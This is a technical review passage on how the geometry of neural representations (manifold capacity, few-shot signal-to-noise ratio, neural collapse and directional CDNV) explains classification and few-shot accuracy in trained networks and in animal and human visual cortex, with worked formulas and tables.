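Using plain geometry instead of effective geometry can completely hide a relationship between geometry and accuracy. Chou and colleagues analysed recordings from the parietal cortex of mice learning to judge whether a series of events came faster or slower than 16 per second. For each session, they computed the geometry of the two clouds of neural activity and compared it with the animal's accuracy. The table gives the correlations over 22 sessions for one example mouse. The plain measures come from the eigenvalues of each cloud's covariance matrix.

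| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.76 |
| Effective radius | −0.89 |
| Effective dimension | −0.91 |
| Plain radius | −0.59 |
| Plain dimension | −0.16 |

The plain dimension was almost unrelated to accuracy, while the effective dimension fell steadily as the mouse improved. An anchor point depends on the competing class, so the effective measures give more weight to variation that makes the two classes hard to separate. But the participation ratio, a plain measure, did well when Chou and colleagues used image classifiers' geometry to predict accuracy on new classes.

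Chou and colleagues repeated the capacity analysis with shuffled labels, which should remove any relationship that depends on the classes. They describe the resulting correlation as not significant, but it was −0.51 (p = 0.014), so something other than the separation of the two classes also changed over the sessions. This change can't account for the rise in capacity with the real labels because its effect was in the opposite direction.

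### Across the layers of vision networks

In 2020, Cohen and colleagues were the first to apply capacity to trained networks on a large scale. They measured AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, three families of image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues report that capacity rose across the layers while the radius and dimension of the clouds fell. The changes were gradual through most of the network and steep in the last stages.

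The clouds in that analysis consisted of images that scored highly for their class. Adding a few awkward or ambiguous photographs could enlarge the clouds and lower the capacity considerably. The trend over layers is informative, but the absolute capacity values apply only to good examples of each class.

Chou and colleagues found a similar rise in the visual system of monkeys, where capacity increased from the image pixels to V4, an intermediate area, and again to the inferotemporal cortex. They used recordings from 126 sites in V4 and 189 in the inferotemporal cortex, with at least 350 images in each of eight categories. Capacity did not increase when the category labels were shuffled, so a general change in activity unrelated to the categories cannot explain the rise.

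The decomposition showed that both radius and dimension fell at each step of that rise. Between V4 and the inferotemporal cortex, the category centres also became less alike, which raised capacity, but their axes became less aligned, which lowered it.

### During training

Training can improve a network's accuracy by changing the features that the hidden layers compute, which researchers call "rich" learning. In "lazy" learning, those features stay almost the same, and training mainly finds a better way to read them out. An accuracy curve does not show which kind of learning has occurred.

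*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* proposes measuring richness by how much capacity increases during training. To test this on networks of known richness, the researchers varied a setting that controls how fast the hidden layers learn relative to the readout. They trained two image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Capacity in the last hidden layer rose more when training was richer.

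The researchers then compared capacity with other measures in networks with one hidden layer. They trained 40 networks at each of eight levels of richness to sort 100 random clouds of 15 points each into two groups. Capacity distinguished the levels better than accuracy, weight change, or two measures of how closely the network's internal similarities match the labels.

Another experiment varied the dimension of the input clouds, so that some networks started with more useful features than others. Capacity ranked these networks correctly, whereas one of the label-matching measures ranked them in the wrong order. A measure of change alone could not rank them, because no training had taken place.

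#### A theorem linking capacity to accuracy

The same paper proves a direct link between capacity and accuracy for one simplified case. A network with a single hidden layer receives Gaussian inputs whose labels depend on one hidden direction. Its readout weights stay fixed, and its hidden weights change by a single step of gradient descent. In the limit where the numbers of inputs, hidden units and training examples grow in proportion, a larger step produces higher capacity and higher accuracy on new examples, so accuracy increases with capacity.

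The proof shows that capacity and accuracy both increase with the step size. Any two quantities that increase with the same setting are increasing functions of each other, so the theorem doesn't show that capacity causes the accuracy. The function relating them also changes with the ratios of inputs, units and examples, so two networks of different shapes could have equal capacity and different accuracy. The theorem uses the capacity of single points with the task's own labels, which is a simpler quantity than the capacity of class clouds under random labels.

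#### Different routes to the same capacity

A network can raise its capacity by reducing the radius of its clouds, their dimension or both. In the networks with one hidden layer, moderately rich training reduced both. In very rich training, both fell at first, and then the radius grew again while the dimension continued to fall. Under the short formula, capacity can rise even as the radius grows if the dimension falls enough. For example, capacity is about 0.5 when R = 0.5 and D = 10, and about 0.63 when R = 0.6 and D = 6.

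The geometry can also keep changing after accuracy has levelled off. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* distinguishes at least four stages in the geometry of VGG-11 as it learned CIFAR-10, although training and test accuracy soon stopped improving. The clouds first became more compact, then more aligned with one another, then less aligned as they moved apart. Finally, their centres became slightly less aligned. The researchers rescaled each measure to between 0 and 1, which shows the order of the stages but hides the size of each change.

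Recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves over time, can reach about the same capacity with different geometry. Researchers trained networks of 300 units on simple decision tasks from neuroscience and varied the rank of the initial connection matrix, which measures how many independent patterns the connections contain. Networks with low initial rank began with lower capacity and gained more, so all the networks ended with about the same capacity. However, those with low initial rank ended with clouds of larger radius and smaller dimension than those with high initial rank.

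#### Capacity as a training objective

If capacity rises as useful features form, one can also train a network to maximise it. Yerxa, Kuang, Simoncelli and Chung did this in 2023 with a method called maximum manifold capacity representations. It needs no labels because it treats several altered copies of each image as a separate class. Computing the full capacity at every training step would be too slow, so the method uses a simpler objective. It scales each copy's activation vector to length one, averages the vectors for each image into a centroid, and maximises the sum of the singular values of the matrix of centroids.

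This objective favours small clouds because the average of unit vectors has length one only if they all point in the same direction. The average of two perpendicular unit vectors, for example, has length 0.71. The objective also favours centroids that point in different directions. Two perpendicular centroids of length one have singular values of 1 and 1, which sum to 2, while two identical ones have singular values of √2 and 0, which sum to 1.41.

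#### Capacity on new classes

High capacity on the training classes does not guarantee high capacity on others. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* took the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted linear probes to their last hidden layer to classify images from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred different classes. As training became richer, probe accuracy first improved and then dropped sharply. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving over the same range, even on blurred or otherwise corrupted images.

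The capacity of the CIFAR-100 clouds was strongly correlated with probe accuracy. The researchers computed this capacity from images of the new classes, so it helps explain the drop but could not have been used to forecast it without those images. Capacity fell for different reasons in the two architectures. In VGG-11, the clouds of the new classes grew in radius, and their axes became more aligned with the centres of other classes. In ResNet-18, the loss came from an increase in dimension.

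## Which geometry decides how well a class is learned from a few examples?

Manifold capacity describes how easily a hyperplane can separate whole clouds. A classifier that learns a new class from one or five examples has only a small sample of the cloud, so its errors also depend on how well those examples represent it. Sorscher and colleagues derived a formula for the few-shot error rate of a prototype classifier that uses only the centroids and covariance matrices of two classes and the number of examples, m.

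### From distances to an error rate

Take two classes, a and b, each with a prototype averaged from m labelled examples, and a test example x from class a. The classifier is right if x is nearer to the prototype of a, so that this difference is positive:

h = ½‖x − prototype of b‖² − ½‖x − prototype of a‖²

Let d be the vector from the centroid of b to the centroid of a, and let e be the displacement of the test example from the centroid of a. Let p and q be the errors of the two prototypes, meaning their displacements from the true centroids of a and b. The test example is then displaced by e − p from the prototype of a and by d + e − q from the prototype of b. Expanding both squares cancels ‖e‖² and leaves seven terms:

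h = ½‖d‖² + ½‖q‖² − ½‖p‖² + e·p − e·q + d·e − d·q

R in this theory is the plain radius, so the squared displacement of a single example has a mean of R². Averaging m examples divides this mean by m, so ‖p‖² has a mean of R_a²/m and ‖q‖² a mean of R_b²/m. The four dot products have a mean of zero, because the test example and the training examples vary independently. The mean of h is therefore

½ [ ‖d‖² + (R_b² − R_a²)/m ]

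The value of h varies around this mean with the choice of test and training examples. If the clouds extend in many directions, each dot product is a sum of many small contributions, so h is approximately Gaussian. The probability that h falls below zero is then H(SNR), where SNR is the mean of h divided by its standard deviation. H is the Gaussian tail function, the area under the standard normal curve to the right of a given value. H(SNR) is 50 percent at an SNR of 0, 16 percent at 1, 2.3 percent at 2 and 0.13 percent at 3.

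Dividing everything by R_a² and keeping the main sources of variation gives the few-shot signal-to-noise ratio for class a:

SNR = ½ [ S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m ] / √( 1/(mD) + O_a + O_b/m )

It has four parts:

- The signal, S = ‖d‖²/R_a², is the squared distance between the centroids relative to the squared radius.
- The bias, R_b²/R_a² − 1, compares the sizes of the two clouds.
- The dimension, D, is the participation ratio of class a. It comes from the variance of e·p.
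- The signal-noise overlaps, O_a and O_b, come from the variances of d·e and d·q. O_a equals S times the share of class a's variance that lies along the line joining the centroids. If the radii are equal, O_b is the same quantity for class b.

### Unequal clouds

Swapping a and b gives the error on test examples of b, which can be very different from the error on a. Suppose S is 0.5 for class a, and b has half the squared radius of a. With one training example per class, the bias of −0.5 cancels the signal, so the classifier gets half of the test examples of a wrong but makes almost no errors on b.

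This happens because a single example of the larger class is usually a poor estimate of its centroid. Test examples of that class are therefore far from their own prototype, and many are closer to the prototype of the compact class. The effect shrinks as m grows. With five examples, D = 40 and no overlap, the error on class a falls to about 0.2 percent.

Sorscher and colleagues found a strong asymmetry of this kind between two flowers, the prairie gentian and the plumbago. Given one example of each, a prototype classifier recognised 87 percent of the prairie gentians but only 44 percent of the plumbagos, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

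### Why high dimension helps

If two classes have equal radius R and S = 0.5, their centroids are only 0.71R apart, which is less than the typical distance of an example from its own centroid. A single training example might therefore seem nearly useless.

In a high-dimensional cloud, however, the displacement of a new example is almost perpendicular to that of the training example. If the cloud varies equally in D directions, the cosine of the angle between them has a typical size of 1/√D. For D = 40 this is 0.16, so the angle is about 9 degrees from a right angle. The squared distance between two examples of the same class is then close to R² + R² = 2R². For two examples of different classes, it is close to 2.5R², because the squared distance between the centroids adds 0.5R². The classifier can use this difference because the distances vary little around these values.

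In a one-dimensional cloud, two examples of the same class may lie on the same side of the centroid or on opposite sides, so their squared distance can range from zero to 4R² or more. This variation is much larger than the difference of 0.5R².

Dimension affects the SNR through the term e·p. At D = 40 and m = 1, this term has a typical size of 0.16R², while the mean of h is 0.25R². Dividing the mean by the typical size gives the SNR of 1.58. Dimension and the number of examples enter the term as the product mD, so doubling either one reduces it by the same amount. The advantage of higher dimension holds only while other properties stay fixed, and higher dimension has the opposite effect on capacity.

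### What more examples cannot fix

The table continues the example with equal radii, S = 0.5 and D = 40. The last two columns add an overlap of 0.01 for both classes, which means 2 percent of each class's variance lies along the line joining the centroids.

| Examples per class | SNR, no overlap | Error | SNR, overlap 0.01 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 6% | 1.18 | 12% |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.3% | 1.51 | 7% |
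| 5 | 3.54 | 0.02% | 1.92 | 3% |
| Unlimited | Infinite | 0 | 2.50 | 0.6% |

Two percent of the variance, if it lies along the line joining the centroids, is enough to raise the five-example error more than a hundredfold. Variation along this line moves test examples towards the wrong centroid, and better prototypes do not reduce it. As m grows, the SNR approaches S/(2√O_a), which is half the distance between the centroids divided by the standard deviation along the line. (In their text, Sorscher and colleagues give this limit with the overlap in place of its square root, which does not follow from their formula.) Directional CDNV, covered in the next section, isolates this variation.

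The term that matters most therefore depends on m. In the example, the terms that shrink as m grows exceed O_a up to about three examples and fall below it from four. In *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, a review of the derivation, Kishida describes this as a crossover from a regime limited by dimension to one limited by overlap.

Kishida's simulations with artificial ellipsoids also show that the normalisation of the overlap matters. With many examples, the error kept falling below the floor that the formula predicted, which Kishida traces to an extra factor of 1/D in the simulated overlap. Defining the overlap by the share of variance along the line, as above, avoids the problem because that definition follows directly from the variance of d·e.

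The short formula also leaves out fluctuations in the lengths of the prototype errors p and q, which add terms that shrink as 1/m². Kishida notes that these terms have little effect on the error with three or more examples. With a single example, they can double the variance, which would raise the 6 percent error in the table to about 13 percent.

The other omitted term, e·q, is small if the two clouds vary in different directions. If they vary in the same directions and by the same amounts, e·q is as large as the dimension term. The five-example error without signal-noise overlap would then be 0.6 percent instead of 0.02 percent.

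A support vector machine can avoid the floor by tilting its boundary away from the direction in which the classes vary, whereas a prototype classifier uses only the class averages. The support vector machine needs enough examples to estimate that variation. Sorscher and colleagues found that, in a ResNet50, the two classifiers performed about equally well up to roughly eight examples per class, after which the support vector machine was better.

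A nearest-neighbour rule assigns a test image to the class of the single closest training example. The number of examples per class, m, that it needs to overtake the prototype rule grows exponentially with the dimension D. The fitted boundary is m = exp(D/10), which gives about 33 examples per class at D = 35.

### Tests on image classes and in monkeys

Sorscher and colleagues tested the formula on their ResNet50 and the 1,000 new categories from ImageNet21k. They used 500 images of each category to compute its centroid and covariance matrix in the network's last hidden layer. For each of the 999,000 ordered pairs of categories, they compared the predicted error with the measured error, averaged over many random draws of training and test images. The measured errors in five-shot learning closely followed the curve H(SNR). Li and colleagues show the same agreement on all pairs for one, two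 and five examples.

This is a demanding test because the pairs range from easy ones, such as a gull and a pizza, to hard ones, such as two species of gull. A formula that got only the average right would not have matched both. However, the geometry came from 500 images per category, far more than the classifier saw. The test therefore shows that these few quantities explain the errors, but not that someone with only five labelled images could compute the SNR well enough to forecast them.

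This simple description works even for clouds of complicated shape because, as Li and colleagues explain, the boundary of a prototype classifier depends only on averages of examples. Capacity is more sensitive to the clouds' exact shape because it depends on anchor points, which are often at their edges.

The formula also works when the prototypes don't come from images. Sorscher and colleagues took word vectors for category names from GloVe, a model trained on text, and mapped them into the ResNet50's activation space by rotating, shifting and rescaling them, fitting the mapping on the network's 1,000 training categories. Prototypes made from the names of new categories gave 93.4 percent accuracy on pairs, slightly more than the 92.0 percent from one image. A version of the SNR for fixed prototypes predicted the errors and explained the higher accuracy. The name-based prototypes were further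 from the true centroids than single images were, but the clouds varied less along the line between two such prototypes.

Sorscher and colleagues also tested the formula on monkey recordings from 168 sites in the inferotemporal cortex and 88 in V4. The monkeys had viewed 50 images of each of 64 computer-generated objects, in different positions, sizes and orientations. The formula again predicted the five-shot errors. Mean accuracy over pairs of objects was 84 percent from the inferotemporal cortex and 69 percent from V4. On the same images, AlexNet reached 80 percent and ResNet50 reached 93 percent.

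Recording only M units lowers the SNR by a factor of √(1 + D/M), where D is the dimension measured in the full population. D was about 12 in the inferotemporal cortex and 35 in the ResNet50. With 200 units, the SNR is about 3 percent too low in the first case and 8 percent in the second, so a few hundred units are enough.

The monkeys and the networks both improved from stage to stage, but their geometry changed differently. In the networks, dimension rose steeply in the early layers and fell again in the last ones, where the signal rose sharply. In the monkeys, dimension was lowest in V4, while the network layers that best predict V4 activity had the highest dimension. A stronger signal in V4 compensated for its low dimension.

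### Signal and dimension in human cortex

St-Yves and colleagues applied the formula to brain scans of eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of natural scenes. They sorted the photographs into 12 broad concepts, such as food and vehicles, and took 580 activity patterns for each concept. The SNR predicted the five-shot error very accurately across pairs of concepts and brain regions. Their version of the formula includes the e·q term.

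They then asked which property accounted for the differences between regions, using a neural network trained to predict each person's brain activity. The network let them estimate responses to ImageNet categories without the noise of repeated scans. The table shows how strongly signal and dimension correlated with the SNR across brain regions and across the first half of the layers in image classifiers.

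| | Human visual cortex | First half of network layers |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.48 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Dimension | −0.25 | 0.40 |

In the cortex, only changes in the signal tended to raise the SNR, and most of the improvement occurred in the early visual areas. The signal fell over the first half of AlexNet and the first 70 percent of ResNet50, then rose abruptly. In the last layers, the networks resembled the cortex, with rising signal and falling dimension.

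The formula treats signal and dimension as separate inputs, but their averages over pairs of concepts had a correlation of −0.86 across regions and layers. Together, signal and dimension explained 97 percent of the variation in overlap. Randomly initialised networks showed the same trade-off between signal and dimension, so training cannot be its only cause. Because of this trade-off, the geometry can change considerably with little effect on accuracy, as it did across the higher visual areas.

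Each measured point in a scan combines the activity of many neurons, which probably makes the dimension look smaller than it is. St-Yves and colleagues mention this as one possible reason they did not find the rise in dimension after V4 that Sorscher and colleagues found in monkeys. Using predicted activity instead of measured activity also gave a much higher SNR, although the main findings were similar with both.

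### Rules a network has never seen

Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, applied the theory to classes defined by abstract rules rather than by kinds of object. They generated rows of three pictures that follow one of 40 rules, such as "all the shapes are the same". They trained networks on 35 rules and tested them on the other five, repeating this for 15 different splits.

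In each test trial, the network processed a sample row and two choice rows, only one of which followed the sample's rule. Shang and colleagues counted the trial as correct if the sample's activation vector was closer to the matching row's than to the other row's. This is one-shot learning with the two choices as prototypes, so the few-shot formula applies. The formula predicted the errors on unseen rules in all four architectures they tested: a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and two networks designed for relational reasoning.

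Signal again mattered most. Within each network, rule types with higher signal had lower error, while dimension was not consistently related to error. The most accurate network, the Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL), gained signal during training but lost dimension and had more overlap.

Shang and colleagues propose an explanation for this trade-off. The activations for the 35 training rules mostly occupied a space of about 35 dimensions. As training increased the signal for unseen rules, the activations for those rules also moved into this space. This pushed their centroids apart but left fewer directions in which each rule's activations could vary.

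The researchers then used the formula as a training objective, penalising each pair of training rules by exp(−SNR). The SCL trained this way had 16.2 percent error on unseen rules, compared with 22.7 percent with the loss function used in prototypical networks. The SNR objective also improved the geometry, producing higher dimension and less overlap than ordinary training on rule labels, but its error did not differ significantly from that of ordinary training (p = 0.26).

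### Tasks that share the same variables

In the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, each class has its own cloud of points. But many tasks divide the same inputs in different ways. Pictures of chairs, for example, can be split by position (left or right), by size (large or small), or by any combination of the two. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2026) derives the average error over all such tasks.

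They describe each input by a list of underlying quantities, called latent variables. A task draws a random hyperplane through the space of these variables and labels the inputs by side. The readout learns from p labelled inputs in total. Its weight vector is the average of the activations, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. If the labels are balanced, this vector points along the difference between the two class means, so the readout is closely related to a prototype classifier. The average error is

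E = (1/π) arctan √( π/(2pc²PR) + 1/f + 1/s − 1 )

PR is the participation ratio of the whole population's activity, not of a single class. The other terms depend on the covariances of activations and latent variables. In a preprint with the same title, Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024) define them through three matrices: Ψ for the covariance of the activations, Ω for that of the latent variables, and Φ for the covariance between the two. With Tr for the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), the definitions are

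c = Tr(ΦΦᵀ) / [Tr(Ψ) Tr(Ω)]

f = Tr(ΦΦᵀ)² / [Tr(Ω) Tr(ΦᵀΦΩ⁻¹ΦᵀΦ)]

s = Tr(ΦΦᵀ)² / [Tr(Ω) Tr(Φᵀ(Ψ − ΦΩ⁻¹Φᵀ)Φ)]

The neural-latent correlation, c, measures how strongly individual units follow the latent variables. The signal-signal factorization, f, is high if the network represents different variables in separate directions and with equal variance. The signal-noise factorization, s, is high if other variation lies outside those directions, so a high s has a similar role to low signal-noise overlap. Raising any of the four terms while the others stay fixed lowers the error.

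Only the term that contains the correlation c and the dimension PR depends on the number of examples p, and it shrinks as 1/p. Correlation and dimension therefore matter most when examples are scarce. The two factorization terms stay the same however many examples there are, so they set a lower limit on the error.

For example, suppose ten units each copy a different latent variable exactly, and the variables are independent with variance 1. Then c is 0.1, PR is 10, f is 1 and s is infinite. The formula gives an error of 12 percent after 100 examples and 4 percent after 1,000, and the error approaches zero as the number of examples grows. Adding independent noise of variance 0.1 to every unit lowers s to 10. The error is then 16 percent after 100 examples and 11 percent after 1,000, and never falls below about 10 percent.

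#### Why the best dimension changes with the number of examples

Both theories contain a term that falls as dimension and the number of examples rise. Yet Wakhloo and colleagues found that the best representation has a lower dimension when examples are scarce than when they are plentiful. This is because the four terms cannot vary independently. Spreading activity over more directions gives more variance to variables that matter less for the average task, which lowers the neural-latent correlation.

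In the best representation, each independent latent variable has its own perpendicular direction. If the variables have variances ω₁, ω₂, …, the variance along direction i should be proportional to

ω_i / (2pω_i + π(ω₁ + ω₂ + …))

For two variables with variances 4 and 1, the formula gives an activity ratio of about 3 to 1 with one example, 1.5 to 1 with ten, and nearly 1 to 1 with a hundred. The lower-variance variable has less influence on the labels of a random task, so a readout trained on few examples does better if the representation mostly suppresses it. With more examples, the readout can learn when that variable matters.

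This does not contradict the few-shot SNR, which rises with dimension when signal and overlap stay the same. The two theories also measure different dimensions, since the few-shot SNR uses the dimension of one class's cloud and the other theory uses the dimension of all the activity.

#### How well the formula held up

Wakhloo and colleagues derived the formula for Gaussian data, then tested it on non-Gaussian data. They used a ResNet50 fine-tuned to locate 12 points on a mouse's body, with the points' 24 coordinates as the latent variables. With 150 training examples, the predicted errors were slightly biased but explained 98.8 percent of the variation in the measured errors. The formula was also accurate for monkey recordings from V4 and the inferotemporal cortex, in tasks based on the position, size and angle of objects.

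In a smaller network trained on many tasks at once, the geometry changed sharply between layers, but the error changed very little. Each step that set negative activations to zero raised the dimension and lowered the neural-latent correlation, and each linear step did the reverse.

Wakhloo and colleagues also looked for the predicted change in dimension in eight rats learning to alternate between the arms of a maze. They used activity from the prefrontal cortex and from CA1, a part of the hippocampus, with the animal's position and velocity as latent variables. During the first four of eight sessions, dimension fell and the neural-latent correlation rose. After the fourth session, both trends reversed, as the theory predicts for an increasingly experienced learner. Wakhloo and colleagues argue that the prediction did not apply earlier because the representations were still far from optimal.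 This is plausible because errors were falling quickly at that stage, but only the later sessions support the prediction.

The formula gives the error of one simple readout, so Wakhloo and colleagues also trained support vector classifiers on the same tasks. The classifiers' errors correlated strongly with the simple readout's errors in every dataset. The four terms are therefore informative about better-trained linear readouts too, though the formula does not give their error rates.

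## How much of the spread within a class causes errors?

When a prototype classifier uses the exact centroids of two classes, only spread along the line joining them can cause errors. Early error bounds nevertheless included spread in every direction, which seemed reasonable because supervised training removes most of the spread within the training classes.

### Classes that shrink towards their centroids

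Researchers often continue training an image classifier after it has stopped making errors on its training examples, because the loss can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase in three families of networks on seven image datasets. They found four changes in the last layer before the output, which they named neural collapse:

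- The activations of each class shrink towards their centroid until the spread within the class is negligible.
- The centroids, measured from their common mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles. With C classes, the cosine of each angle approaches −1/(C − 1), so ten centroids end up about 96 degrees apart.
- The output weights for each class line up with its centroid.
- The network's decisions approach those of a nearest-centroid classifier.

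Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argued that the shrinkage of within-class spread in training examples extends to new examples and, if a network has trained on enough classes, to new classes of a similar kind. They measured it with the class-distance normalized variance (CDNV), the average squared radius of two classes divided by the squared distance between their centroids. For classes of equal radius, the CDNV is the reciprocal of the signal S in the few-shot SNR.

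In networks trained on between 5 and 60 classes, training on more classes raised the class-distance normalized variance (CDNV) of those classes, but lowered the CDNV of new classes and improved five-shot accuracy. In most of the datasets, the CDNV of new classes remained well above that of the training classes.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) disputes how much collapse explains. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the training examples collapsed but the test examples did not, and more collapse on the training data could go with worse transfer to other tasks. These results are compatible with those of Galanti and colleagues, who found that the spread of new examples decreases, not that it vanishes.

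The error bounds based on CDNV are also very loose. For two classes with n labelled examples each, Galanti and colleagues showed that the error of a prototype classifier is at most

16 × CDNV × (1 + 1/n)

With five examples, the bound is below 50 percent only if the CDNV is below 0.026, which means the centroids are more than six radii apart. In the few-shot example with S = 0.5, the CDNV is 2 and the bound is 3,800 percent, although the five-shot error was at most about 3 percent. Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, removed some assumptions that were hard to justify in practice but describe their new bounds as typically loose too.

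### Why self-supervised classes stay spread out

Self-supervised training uses no class labels. In contrastive methods such as SimCLR, the loss pulls altered copies of an image together and pushes different images apart, including images of the same class. The loss therefore does not directly favor shrinking a class to a point.

*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Yang and Galanti, 2025) explains why such a network can still organise images by class. With 100 classes of equal size, only about 1 percent of the images that the loss pushes away from a given image share its class. The loss is therefore close to a supervised version that never pushes images of the same class apart.

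Networks trained with similar losses can still differ in geometry. Luthra and colleagues trained networks on *mini*ImageNet with each loss, then built a nearest-centroid classifier from 100 labelled examples of each of its 100 classes. The classifier was 69.0 percent accurate with the self-supervised network and 79.8 percent accurate with the supervised one. Supervised training reduced the CDNV greatly, and self-supervised training only modestly.

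To explain why the self-supervised classes were still fairly easy to learn, Luthra and colleagues introduced the directional CDNV:

V = σ²/d²

Here d is the distance between the centroids of classes a and b, and σ² is the variance of class a along the line joining them. Swapping the classes can change V, because class b may have a different variance along that line.

Plain CDNV counts variance in all directions. Its definition varies by a factor of two between papers, and the rest of this section uses the larger version:

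V_all = (R_a² + R_b²)/d²

Suppose both classes have radius R, S is 0.5, and 2 percent of each class's variance lies along the line between the centroids. Then V is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, while V_all is 2/0.5 = 4. V_all is a hundred times larger, mostly because it includes variation that has no effect on a classifier with exact centroids.

### A guarantee and a prediction

When the centroids are known, a point from class a is misclassified as b only if it is displaced from its centroid by at least d/2 towards b. By Chebyshev's inequality, which counts displacements in both directions, the probability of this is at most σ²/(d/2)², or 4V. If V is 0.03, the error rate is at most 12 percent.

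If the cloud is Gaussian along the line, the few-shot SNR determines the error rate. As the number of examples grows, the SNR approaches d/(2σ), which equals 1/(2√V). For V = 0.03, this limit is 2.89, and the error is about 0.2 percent.

The error is at most 12 percent for every cloud with V = 0.03, but the prediction of 0.2 percent assumes that the cloud is Gaussian. An error of 2 percent on a heavy-tailed cloud would be within the 12 percent bound but ten times the Gaussian prediction.

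The guarantee can be tightened slightly, since only displacements towards the other class cause errors. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, lowers the limit to

4V / (1 + 4V)

For V = 0.03 this is 10.7 percent. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, point out that no better limit is possible from the variance alone, because some distributions reach it. In this case, 10.7 percent of the examples would lie exactly on the boundary, at 0.5d from the centroid towards b, and the other 89.3 percent would lie 0.06d from the centroid in the opposite direction. The mean displacement is then zero and the variance is 0.03d², as required. (Points on the boundary count as errors.)

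When V is small, 4V/(1 + 4V) is almost 4V, so a general bound of the form "a constant times V" needs a constant of at least 4 unless it assumes more about the cloud's shape. The 2025 bound of Luthra and colleagues had a constant of 14, which gives 42 percent for V = 0.03 even with unlimited examples.

### The cost of estimating the centroids

A classifier that learns from m examples per class has only approximate centroids. The 2026 bound on its error for class a against class b is

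error ≤ [4V + (√E₁ + √E₂ + √E₃)²] / [1 + (R_b² − R_a²)/(md²)]²

with

E₁ = (4V_all² + V_all)/m

E₂ = V_all/m

E₃ = (Θ + 2(m − 1)V_all²)/m³

The proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to the difference between the test example's squared distances to the two prototypes. The denominator comes from the mean of this difference and corrects for unequal radii, as the bias does in the few-shot SNR. E₁ covers the interaction between the test example's position and the prototype errors, and E₂ covers prototype errors along the line joining the centroids.

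E₃ comes from the squared lengths of the prototype errors. It includes the fourth-moment term Θ, the mean fourth power of an example's distance from its centroid, summed over both classes and divided by d⁴. A few very distant examples can make Θ large, and even one of them in a small training set can move a prototype considerably. This effect shrinks quickly as the training set grows, because Θ is divided by m³.

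The table shows the bound for classes of equal radius with V = 0.03, assuming every example lies about one radius from its centroid. The last column gives the Gaussian prediction of the few-shot SNR for classes with dimension D = 40.

| Examples per class | Bound, V_all = 1 | Bound, V_all = 4 | Prediction, V_all = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Above 100% | Above 100% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 23% | Above 100% | 0.2% |
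| 1,000 | 13% | 23% | 0.2% |
| Unlimited | 12% | 12% | 0.2% |

Plain CDNV therefore still matters when examples are scarce. At V_all = 4, the bound falls below 50 percent only with about 300 examples per class, compared with a little over 30 at V_all = 1.

Much of the gap between the bound and the prediction comes from how they treat the dimension D. The few-shot SNR rises with D, and a high D makes learning from one or five examples possible. The bound does not depend on D, because its proof covers the worst case, in which all the variation lies in one direction.

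### What happens during self-supervised training

Luthra and colleagues trained networks on *mini*ImageNet for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, with the self-supervised methods SimCLR, VICReg, MAE, and DINO-v2. SimCLR and VICReg compare altered copies of images, MAE reconstructs hidden parts of an image, and DINO-v2 trains a network to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself.

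Directional CDNV fell from roughly 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.125, while plain CDNV fell only modestly and sometimes rose for a while. The pattern was the same on training and test images, and grouping the 100 classes into ten broader ones, such as birds and dogs, did not change it.

If the centroids are known and each class's points follow a Gaussian distribution, the change in directional CDNV would reduce the error between two classes from about 24–36 percent to 0.2–8 percent. The guaranteed upper bound on this error, 4V, falls from 200 percent or more, which is uninformative, to about 12–50 percent. Plain CDNV would have barely reflected this improvement.

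The researchers also split within-class variance into the part along the line between class centroids and the part perpendicular to it. The variance along the line fell rapidly, while much of the perpendicular variance remained. Earlier SimCLR experiments by Luthra and colleagues had shown a similar contrast, with directional CDNV falling about tenfold.

### Testing the bound on pairs of classes

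Luthra and colleagues tested the bound on publicly available pretrained networks, including self-supervised vision models and two models trained on images paired with text, CLIP and SigLIP. They drew two *mini*ImageNet classes at random, built a prototype classifier from m examples of each, and measured its error on test images. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

The new bound fell below 50 percent, the error rate of guessing, at moderate values of m. In the same tests, a version of the 2025 bound with corrections that shrink only as 1/√m stayed above 50 percent. In the 2025 paper, a version with optimised constants fell below 45 percent at 500 examples per class but was still 25 percent at a million examples per class.

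Luthra and colleagues report that their new bound closely tracks the measured error. Sorscher and colleagues tested the few-shot SNR much more extensively, on 999,000 ordered pairs of classes. The vision-only models in Luthra and colleagues' experiment had also already trained, without labels, on ImageNet images that include all of *mini*ImageNet, so the experiment tests learning new labels more than recognising unfamiliar kinds of object.

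The guarantee also holds strictly only for the true centroids and variances, which researchers must estimate from labelled examples. Five examples per class are too few to estimate them reliably, as with the few-shot SNR.

The bound also applies to the best linear readout, which can be no worse than a prototype classifier because a prototype classifier is itself linear. A linear probe trained on a few examples may not find that readout, so its error can be higher.

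### More than two classes

With more than two classes, an example can be closer to any of several wrong centroids than to its own. Luthra and colleagues use the union bound, which limits the total error by adding up the bounds for all the wrong classes. With 100 classes and V = 0.03 for every pair, the sum is 99 × 12 percent, or 1,188 percent. Even with known centroids, the average V would have to be below about 0.0013 to guarantee an error below 50 percent.

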